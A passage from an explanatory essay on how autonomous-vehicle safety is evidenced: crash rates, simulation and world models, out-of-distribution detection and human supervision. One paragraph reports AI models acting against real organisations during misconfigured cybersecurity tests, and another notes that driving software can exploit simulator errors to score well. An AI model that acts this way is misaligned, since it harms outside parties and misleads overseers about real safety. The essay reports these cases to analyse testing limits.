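Software updates raise a similar problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that each update could invalidate earlier experience. Suppose a company updates its software weekly and drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026. If only the current version's miles counted, a week without a serious crash would give an upper bound of 0.75 serious crashes per million miles, more than three times the human benchmark.

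Most updates leave most of the software alone, so some earlier miles are still evidence about today's software, but treating all 271 million that way is too generous. Waymo pools the miles from its different versions and points out that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. If one update made the cars worse, though, the older miles would hide much of the decline for months. Publishing results separately for each quarter would help, although the small counts would make each quarter's figure uncertain.

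Averages can also conceal particular dangers, which Koopman calls risk hot-spots. These include negligent driving and risks that a new technology moves from one group of people to another. The driverless cars that entered floodwater did so when Waymo's overall injury rate was very low. Cummings mentions that Waymo also had to recall its cars because they kept driving round stopped school buses. Nobody was hurt, so these incidents do not appear in the injury figures, but a car that repeatedly passes stopped school buses may eventually hit a child.

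### Four ways to simulate driving

Because real deaths are too rare to count, Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

These results suggest that Waymo's cars would prevent many deaths, but the sample contains only situations in which people failed. It leaves out situations that people handle easily but software does not, such as when a car has hit a pedestrian and should stay put, so a car could avoid every fatal crash in Chandler's records and still cause new ones elsewhere.

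The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive, or log, through new software. The sensor data are real, so this is a good way to check whether the software now detects something an earlier version missed. It is less useful for testing what the car should do next, because the other road users cannot react. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind will continue along its recorded path and may pass through the simulated car.

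Engineers can turn one driving log into hundreds of simulated tests by changing details. They might make a pedestrian walk faster, delay the car's braking or make a dry road wet. Because these tests stay close to something that happened, they are believable but cover a limited range of situations.

Engineers can generate scenes without a matching recording. They can specify a road layout, weather and traffic by hand, or have software search for arrangements that make the car fail. A generative model can also add images of conditions that are scarce in the training data, or move objects in a lidar scan. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys many such methods, including one that steers simulated vehicles towards dangerous but physically plausible behaviour.

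A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next moment of a scene from the current scene and a proposed action. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so other road users can respond to the simulated car. The driving software can practise millions of manoeuvres in the model, and engineers can use the same model to test the software.

Errors build up in world models because each prediction starts from the last. If every step lasts a tenth of a second and increases the existing error by 5%, an error at the start will be about 130 times as large after ten seconds. Zeng and Dong describe several designs that reduce this drift, but they warn that more realistic images do not necessarily lead to safer driving. A simulated street may look perfect even though its drivers give way more readily than real ones do.

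Software trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, for instance by pulling out in front of cars that always brake in time. If it were then tested in the same simulator, this habit would raise its score. A different simulator would be a better test, though two simulators built from the same recordings may share mistakes.

### A simulated failure rate depends on real frequencies

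A simulator can stage a rare event as often as engineers like. To turn the results into a failure rate for the road, they have to know how often the event really happens:

failures per mile = Σ pᵢfᵢ

Here pᵢ is how often scenes of type i occur per mile, and fᵢ is the share of those scenes in which the car fails. The simulator estimates fᵢ, but pᵢ has to come from road data or somebody's judgement.

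Suppose engineers simulate a child running out from behind a lorry 100,000 times, and the car hits the child 500 times. The failure rate in the simulation is 0.5%, with a small margin of error. If a child runs out like this once every million miles, the car will hit about 5 children in a billion miles. If it happens once every 100,000 miles, the car will hit about 50. Another million simulated runs would make the 0.5% more precise, but they would not show how often children run out on real roads, so engineers still could not tell whether to expect 5 collisions or 50.

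By the rule of three, a kind of event that Waymo's cars have never encountered in 271 million miles could still occur as often as once every 90 million miles. If each such event killed one person, it would by itself cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the overall American road death rate. Simulation cannot rule this out, because it does not show how often the event occurs on real roads.

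A failure rate estimated from simulation leaves out scenes that nobody has thought of, which amounts to assuming they never cause a failure. A developer could add an allowance for them, but would have to estimate how common they are and how badly the car would handle them. Two honest teams using the same simulator could reach very different failure rates by making different assumptions about what the car will encounter on the road.

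### How well simulated results match real ones

The most direct way to measure a simulator's accuracy is to run the same software through the same event in simulation and in reality. Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless trucks, announced in March 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, after comparing its truck's path in matched track tests and simulations. The company's own figure is useful evidence about how the truck steers and brakes, but track tests include only events that engineers already know how to stage.

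Even an imperfect simulator can reduce the real driving needed if its results rise and fall with real ones. Engineers can run the same scenes in both, measure the correlation ρ between the results, and use a very large number of simulated runs to correct the estimate from the road. In the best case, this cuts the real miles needed for a given precision to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original. The 8.8 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock would fall to about 1.7 billion with a correlation of 0.9, but only to 6.6 billion with a correlation of 0.5. However, to estimate the correlation for fatal crashes, engineers would need data from many real fatal crashes, which they don't have.

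The public evidence of a gap at Waymo consists mainly of failures on the road. Waymo reported billions of virtual miles, yet in 2025 and 2026 its cars passed stopped school buses and entered floodwater. Outsiders cannot tell whether its simulator lacked these scenes, portrayed them wrongly, or revealed a weakness that engineers thought too rare to matter. Each problem would need a different remedy. Zeng and Dong describe the gap between purely synthetic simulators and reality as substantial. They also point to a mismatch between how well models predict recorded scenes and how safely they drive when their actions affect what happens next.

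Tests can also unintentionally affect real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, disclosed that some of its models had acted against real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The harm came from a failure to separate the test environment from the live one. An action that is acceptable against a practice target can damage a working system. Any autonomous system whose test software can send commands over a network needs the same separation, so that a simulated order does not reach a real vehicle.

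### What road driving uncovered

Cummings argues that simulation alone cannot make any system that learns from data ready for successful deployment. Her main evidence is the crashes of 2023. She writes that developers had anticipated missed detections and poor plans, but the two most common categories, false detections and mistakes after other people's unexpected actions, emerged only in real-world driving.

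Uber's braking delay in the Tempe crash complicates the history of false detections, because it shows that at least one developer knew about false alarms years before driverless taxis became common. But Uber was testing on public roads at the time, so its experience is compatible with Cummings's broader claim that physical testing matters.

Developers' accounts do not contradict her either. Waymo counts simulated driving as part of its software's experience, but it does not claim that simulation is enough. It describes a range of checks before each release and uses its crash record to test later whether those checks worked. Engineers based both the Chandler reconstructions and the simulations that followed the Tempe crash on events that had already happened on a road.

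Simulation can also find failures that nobody has seen, but only if the simulator models the conditions that cause them. Software that searches through combinations of rain, roadworks and traffic officers may find one that the car mishandles long before a fleet encounters it. But if the simulator treats water as a flat, reflective surface, no number of simulated floods will reveal that deep water can float the car.

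Cummings is mainly concerned with weapons, and wants governments to build physical test ranges for them. A range would expose weapons to real smoke, mud and radio interference, and would probably reveal faults that simulation misses. But it could run relatively few trials. Even a thousand trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, and the result would apply only to the conditions that the range could reproduce.

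## Whether a system can recognise the limits of its data

Testing cannot reveal every dangerous situation before a car meets it. A developer could accept this if the car recognised at the time that it could not handle the situation, and then slowed down or asked for help. The third premise of the argument for supervision is that a learned system cannot reliably do this.

A system needs three abilities to recognise the limits of its data, and it can have one without the others. The first is reporting calibrated confidence on familiar inputs, so that the system is right in nine out of ten cases where its confidence is 90%. The second is detecting that an input is unlike its training data. The third is detecting that something relevant is missing from the input, such as a traffic light that should be hanging over a junction. Engineers have good methods for calibrating confidence, but this is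 the least useful of the three abilities in an unfamiliar situation.

### Honest confidence on familiar inputs

A neural network that sorts objects gives each possible label a raw score and then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The usual formula is

pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zₖ is the raw score for label k and T is normally 1. Raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "pole" give the pedestrian a share of 94%. Engineers treat this share as the network's confidence, although nothing in the formula makes it a true probability.

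A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the objects it labels with 94% confidence, about 94% should have the correct label. Neural networks are often overconfident, and engineers can correct much of this after training. They compare confidence with accuracy on labelled images the network has not seen, then adjust T until the two agree. With T = 2, the pedestrian's share in the example falls from 94% to 74%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the network makes just as many mistakes but is less confident about them.

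Calibration is an average over the images the engineers used. If nearly all of them show clear days, predictions with the same stated confidence may be right 94% of the time by day and far less often in fog. The network's confidence scores also have to add up to 100% across the labels it has, so an object that fits none of them still receives one, sometimes with high confidence.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

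Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, large enough to include the true one with a probability that the engineer chooses. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as requiring no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version. With 500 calibration images and a permitted error rate α of 10%, it works like this:

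1. Engineers set aside 500 labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. For each image, they subtract the share that the network gave to the true label from 1. The result is high when the network was badly wrong.
3. They sort the 500 results and take the 451st smallest as a cut-off.
4. For a new image, the software computes the same quantity for every possible label and keeps the labels at or below the cut-off.

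A clear image might produce the set {pedestrian}, and a murky one {pedestrian, cyclist, pole}. The guarantee is

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

which is 90% here. It holds even if the network is poor, though a poor network will produce sets too large to be of much use.

The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the 500 calibration images, meaning that every order of the 501 images is equally probable. The new image's result is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 451 with probability 451/501, just over 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates state the theorem for independent draws from one distribution, a stricter condition.

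Distribution shift breaks this reasoning because images from harder conditions tend to rank near the top. Suppose 95% of the calibration images show clear weather and 5% show fog, and the sets contain the true label for 92% of the clear images and 52% of the foggy ones. The average is then 90%, which matches the guarantee. If the car moves to a city where half the images are foggy, the average drops to 72%, but the software still produces its sets as if it were 90%. If an object's true label is not on the list, the set can never contain it.

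The example also shows that the guarantee gave little assurance in fog even before the move. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this simple version tends to cover hard groups too little and easy ones too much, and they describe remedies for that and for some kinds of shift. The remedies for shift need either an estimate of how the new conditions differ or recent labelled examples from them, and a car has neither when it first enters an unfamiliar situation.

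### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the training data. The simplest flags any image for which the network's confidence in its most likely class is below a threshold.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 14 image classifiers. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. At that setting, detectors based on the classifier's confidence also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images. They argue that low confidence reflects difficulty in choosing between known labels, rather than the unfamiliarity of the image. A familiar photograph that contains two objects can produce low confidence, while a network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them.

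Another method measures distance from the training data. Just before it chooses a label, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, its features. Engineers calculate the average features of each training class and how much they vary. The distance of a new image from a class is then given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the image's features, μ the class average and Σ the variation. Dividing by the variation means that a difference counts for more in a feature that hardly varies within the class. The detector flags an image that is far from every class.

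The distance method fails when the network never learned the features that would set the new object apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Given one image of a dog and one of a familiar class, the method identified the dog as the unfamiliar one about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two were much the same.

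Engineers can also train several networks from different starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The networks should agree where training examples are plentiful and be free to differ elsewhere. But Li and colleagues point out that with ever more familiar data, the models become confident in all their answers, including those on images unlike any in the data. In a small experiment with a related method, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. In their 2025 review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli consider such methods adequate for checking a model before release and for low-risk systems, but not for most safety-critical systems while they are running.

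One fix is to give the network an extra label for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues did this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra label. The network recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. Larger models also do better, but the improvement is slow. Even a very large model trained on internet-scale data left an error of more than 5% on a difficult comparison, and no method based on that model's features could have removed it.

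These tests used single photographs, mostly sorted into everyday categories. A car has more information, from video, lidar and a map. Large models that connect images with text may also do better. Hodge and colleagues cite a result in which one such model, CLIP, was over 90% accurate at detecting unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. However, it needed the names of the unfamiliar categories, and listing those is much of the problem.

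### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably identify mistakes, because a system can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under black ceilings, but networks often become uncertain in such cases because they cannot identify the colour as irrelevant.

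A system can also fail on familiar input. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a car's sign-reading software for the European market might fail. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but has too few training examples. The software may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data. A detector that looks only for novelty would miss this last failure because the input is familiar.

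The review also criticises researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in the 1% of cases that cause crashes, and the consequences of an error depend on the rest of the vehicle. Speed matters too, because even an accurate method is useless if it raises the alarm after the car has hit something. Yet the review found that very few papers report how long their methods take to run, and fewer still report the longest time they might take.

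### What can be learned in principle

Better engineering might overcome some of these failures, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in some settings no method can work in general. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets ever closer to the best possible error as the data grow. The algorithm must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a given family. This is impossible if the family has no restrictions, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can then overlap. It can be impossible even when they never overlap. Suppose the training data contain pedestrians up to 2 metres tall. The data don't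 determine whether a figure of 2.1 metres is a tall pedestrian or something new, such as a person on stilts.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection of unfamiliar inputs is learnable in some realistic settings, including when images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. For one common type of network, when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem is little help in deciding how much data to collect. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

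In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that an algorithm cannot always learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, even when they don't overlap with familiar ones and there is no limit fixed in advance on how much data it can use. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they are always at least some fixed distance from the familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can say in advance how many examples are enough.

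No such gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes is guaranteed on the road. A speed-limit sign altered with tape differs from an ordinary sign by a few dark pixels, and a child in a cardboard box may look much like a box. Hodge and colleagues describe the difference in performance between obvious and subtle cases as an open problem. Under the theory, detectors could therefore recognise a camera covered in mud or a street unlike any in the data, but they are less likely to recognise unfamiliar scenes that closely resemble familiar ones.

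### Why most alarms would be false

Rarity causes a separate difficulty, which would remain even with a much better detector than those in Li and colleagues' tests. Suppose 1 camera frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00095

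or about 1 in 1,000. At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and an unfamiliar frame about once in three hours.

Catching 100% of unfamiliar frames instead of 95% would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, because nearly all the alarms come from familiar frames. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 frames to about 1 in 100,000. Hodge and colleagues consider a missed unfamiliar input worse than a false alarm in safety-critical systems, but warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it.

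Combining frames can help a great deal, since an unfamiliar scene usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when it flags three frames in a row, and 1 in 100,000 groups of three frames is unfamiliar. If errors in different frames are independent, the detector wrongly flags one in a million familiar groups and catches 86% of unfamiliar ones. About 90% of alarms are then real.

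Successive frames are nearly identical, so their errors are not independent. If a reflection on a wet road triggers the detector once, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. If a tenth of the single-frame false alarms last for all three frames, the false-alarm rate for groups of three is about 1 in 1,000, and only about 1 alarm in 120 is real. The share of alarms that are real is still roughly nine times higher than with single frames, though waiting for three frames adds a short delay.

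Software can also add up weak evidence instead of counting alarms. Hodge and colleagues describe one system that does so with a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher. For each stretch of video, the software calculates p, the probability that a familiar stretch would look at least this odd. It then combines k stretches into

X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

and compares X with the values that chance would produce. Five stretches that each have a p of 0.1 are unremarkable separately, but together they have a p of about 0.01. This calculation also assumes independence, so it exaggerates the evidence when one lasting reflection affects all five stretches. Waiting for different evidence, such as a lidar reading or a view from another angle, is worth more than waiting for another copy of the same image.

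### Noticing what is missing

A detector of unfamiliar inputs examines what the sensors have recorded. If haze hides a stopped lorry, the image may look like an empty road, which is among the most familiar scenes in any driving dataset.

Software can notice that something is missing only if it has an expectation to compare with its input. A map can show that a junction should have a traffic light, and the track of a pedestrian detected a second ago can show where that person should be now. The Cruise software needed this second kind of expectation when it lost track of the woman the Nissan had hit. Software can also work out which areas a parked lorry hides and mark them as unseen rather than empty. These methods work, but only for the kinds of absence that engineers anticipated. If a tree hides a temporary traffic light from the camera and the light is not on any map, nothing would prompt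 the software to look for it.

A related failure occurs when a model's report omits a hazard that is present in its input. To study this, Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 scenarios about chest scans and 36 about driving. Each described what the model had to report on and included a serious hazard nobody had asked about. A driving scenario might describe the vehicle ahead and mention a child entering the road. Four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered under three instructions.

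| Instruction | Hazard reported, chest scans | Hazard reported, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything important | about 100% | about 100% |
| Report on one thing | 8% to 53% | 58% to 97% |
| Report on one thing and mention nothing else | 0% | 8% to 33% |

The bottom row partly measures obedience, because the instruction forbade any mention of the hazard. The middle row is more worrying because the models often left out hazards when an ordinary request directed them elsewhere, even though the top row shows they could report them. People behave similarly. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a small picture of a gorilla in the scan.

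Most of these models were small or already old by 2026, but Shin also ran 24 of the chest-scan scenarios on three larger ones. GPT-5 left out the hazard in every usable answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro in at least 91%. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases despite the narrow instructions, so the omission is not inevitable. A second model that checked the narrow reports for omissions recovered all 24 missing hazards, but raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 scenarios without a hazard. A radiologist might tolerate that false-alarm rate, but it would be far too high for a car that ran the check every second.

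The study has clear limits as evidence about cars. None of the models was driving, one author built the scenarios from templates, and two of the four tested models also judged the answers. The hazards were spelled out in text, so the models did not have to find them in a street scene. But engineers also narrow what perception software reports when they build it around a list of objects, and such software could discard a hazard that the sensors recorded clearly. The study does not test whether models notice hazards absent from the input. For that, Shin points to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test subtitled "Language models can't tell what's missing", which asks language models what someone has deleted from a text.

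### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

The third premise, that a system cannot recognise the limits of its data, is well supported for hazards missing from the input and for unfamiliar scenes that resemble familiar ones. It is weaker for very unusual inputs and obvious sensor faults, which software can often detect. Even when the software detects them, the car still needs a safe way to respond.

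Whether it should act on an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and on what the response costs. Acting is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, B is the harm the response prevents if it is, and C is the harm it causes if it is not. If only 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, B has to be about 1,000 times C. Easing off the accelerator in a quiet street might pass that test. Braking to a halt on a motorway would not.

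Slowing down is usually the least disruptive response to uncertainty. Going from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour reduces the energy of a collision by 64%. It also lets the sensors capture more frames of each metre of road and gives the software more time to resolve the uncertainty. Slowing down is less suitable on fast roads, where a slow car is itself an obstacle.

If the car cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, normally a stop at the roadside or in its lane. The risk is minimal only compared with the other options and may still be high. A driver doing 110 kilometres an hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 110 metres to stop under hard braking. If fog limits visibility to 60 metres, that driver will hit a car stopped in the lane unless there is room to swerve. Fog is also one of the conditions most likely to make a driverless car stop, so these stops may happen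 when they are most dangerous. A stationary car can also block a fire engine or a level crossing.

The car has to choose where to stop without understanding the situation well enough to do so. It should stay where it is after a crash if a person is underneath, as in the Cruise case, but pulling over is usually right in a live motorway lane. A fixed rule to always stay put or always pull over will therefore sometimes be wrong.

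Some researchers want software to work out a suitable fallback on the spot. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, a system for mobile robots that uses large general models to propose a fallback and accepts it if it is not close to a known failure. This is a sensible filter for familiar dangers, but in a new situation a plan may be far from every known failure only because nobody has tried it there.

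Aircraft have fewer fallback options. A small drone can hover until its battery runs low, or land if the ground below is clear, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere it can land.

A car can also request advice from a remote operator, but only if its software has detected a problem. Cruise's software detected a collision but misclassified it, so the car pulled over without waiting for advice.

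## Whether a person watching the system can step in

When a car misses a hazard and doesn't detect the mistake, a supervisor has to notice the problem without a warning and act before it causes harm. The fourth premise of the argument for supervision is that people can do both. Psychologists and engineers have studied this for decades in factories, cockpits, hospitals and cars, and many of their findings are discouraging.

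### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic objection to relying on a person to step in comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where operators watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. These are often the hardest tasks, and automation also takes away the practice and attention the operator needs to handle them.

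Manual skills fade when people stop using them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. A takeover also usually means something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

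Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. This is a serious problem for learned systems, which cannot reliably detect the limits of their own data.

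Regular practice helps, by hand or in a simulator, but nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Bainbridge suggested teaching general strategies for such cases, and added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training because they give people the least practice. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea, arguing that the standard remedies, including training, procedures and better design, can add to the problem.

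Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, BlueCruise, relies largely on the driver to avoid a stopped car on a fast road at night. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) explains that above 65 miles an hour, the system's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that have been stationary since the sensors first detected them. Ford chose this limit because the software might mistake signs or bridges for stopped cars and brake unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking can still respond, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect this to work reliably at high speed in the dark. Ford did not spell out the cruise control's limit in the owner's manual.

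### Which parts of the task a machine takes over

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person objects within a set time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores people. Requiring approval gives people a reason to look at each action, but if they can only veto, an action can go ahead because they weren't paying attention.

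In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four parts that engineers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that marks possible growths during a bowel examination helps with the first two and leaves the rest to the doctor. A Level 2 car automates much of all four, and the driver mostly checks the result. Findings from medicine therefore need care when applied to cars, because doctors who use such software still do most of the job.

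### Drivers who stop watching

Drivers using partial automation can become distracted, even though a road holds people's attention better than the barely moving dials watched by Bainbridge's plant operators. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) followed 29 people for four weeks while they used Pilot Assist, a Volvo system that handles steering and speed. In the second fortnight, the drivers were more likely to be doing something distracting with their hands, or to have both hands off the wheel, when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. This behaviour increased over time in two of the three groups, while the third was already doing it often in the first fortnight.

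The sample is small, and automation may not have caused all the difference, since people might switch it on in order to use their phones. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a study of more than 230 drivers, observed for up to 18 months, that should help settle this. It also notes that most earlier research tested the first versions of these systems.

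A lapse of attention can be fatal. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise at about 75 miles an hour hit a stationary Honda at night and killed the Honda's driver. According to the NTSB, the Ford driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for one second in total. Neither he nor the car braked. Moments earlier, the driver of a car ahead had seen the Honda in time to change lanes and avoid it.

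### Accepting what the machine does

A supervisor can look straight at a hazard and still fail to act, because the machine has been right so far. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes a test-track experiment in which drivers supervised a highly reliable car for half an hour before the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and the researchers had told them about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

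Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

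| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of these cases wrong. The radiologists came to trust the product after only ten correct suggestions, while a driver may see a car handle thousands of miles correctly before its first serious mistake.

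The effect is sometimes smaller. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment with X-ray images, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. One likely reason is that participants gave their own answer before they saw the feedback, so they had something to compare it with. A driver supervising a moving car can't easily do this, because the car steers and brakes without the driver deciding first.

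### Skills that fade without practice

The evidence on lost skill is more mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers a study of 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced software that marks possible growths, their detection rate in examinations without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers compared periods before and after the change, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

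A larger trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before they used the software, and in 30.0% after the researchers took it away. A fall to about 26% is still within the statistical uncertainty, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. But the result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, at least after a fairly short period of use.

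These doctors kept handling the camera and searching for growths themselves, so a better parallel for supervisors is a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, who tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If supervisors of driverless cars lose skills in the same way, they may still steer well but be slow to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge was therefore probably right to worry about diagnosis, but had less reason to worry about manual control, at least for people who learned it thoroughly.

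### Five seconds at motorway speed

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor needs time to step in. In studies of drivers, takeover time usually means the interval between a request to take over and the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or pedals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. In one earlier analysis it draws on, covering 520 results, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. In another, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. These 1,143 takeovers took place in manufacturers' road tests, so most of the drivers were probably professionals who expected to intervene.

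The average response time is a poor guide to how much warning a system should give, because some people take much longer to respond. Drivers are also still in danger when they first brake. Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds, which left an average of 6 seconds after the driver's first response.

At 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 150 metres during a five-second takeover. Braking hard to a stop takes about another 56 metres, so the driver needs just over 200 metres in all. The table shows how long a driver has before they must brake to stop short of an obstacle.

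| Warning before reaching the obstacle | Distance to the obstacle | Time left before the driver must brake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 300 metres | 8.1 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 150 metres | 3.1 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 60 metres | 0.1 seconds |

A system can give ten seconds' warning of a limit it can predict, such as the end of a mapped motorway, but no warning of a hazard it has not detected. The driver's time to respond to such a hazard starts only when the driver notices it. If a stopped car comes into view 150 metres ahead while the driver is glancing at a screen for two seconds, only 1.1 seconds remain when the driver looks up. The driver might still be able to steer round the car if the next lane is free. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests notifying operators when a system reaches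 the edge of its operational design domain, but accepts that this may be difficult to detect.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems on ordinary roads. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. Many drivers can therefore recognise a problem without waiting for the system to hand over. But the dataset contains only takeovers, so it cannot show how often drivers missed a hazard. Many of the recordings also came from people who had chosen to install openpilot, an add-on driving system, and who may be more attentive than most drivers.

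Noticing a problem did not end the danger at once. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated how soon the two would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A driver who intervenes at the last moment may therefore crash despite responding correctly.

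Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Automatic emergency braking is such a response, although the BlueCruise crashes show that its reliability depends on speed and light.

### Making drivers pay attention

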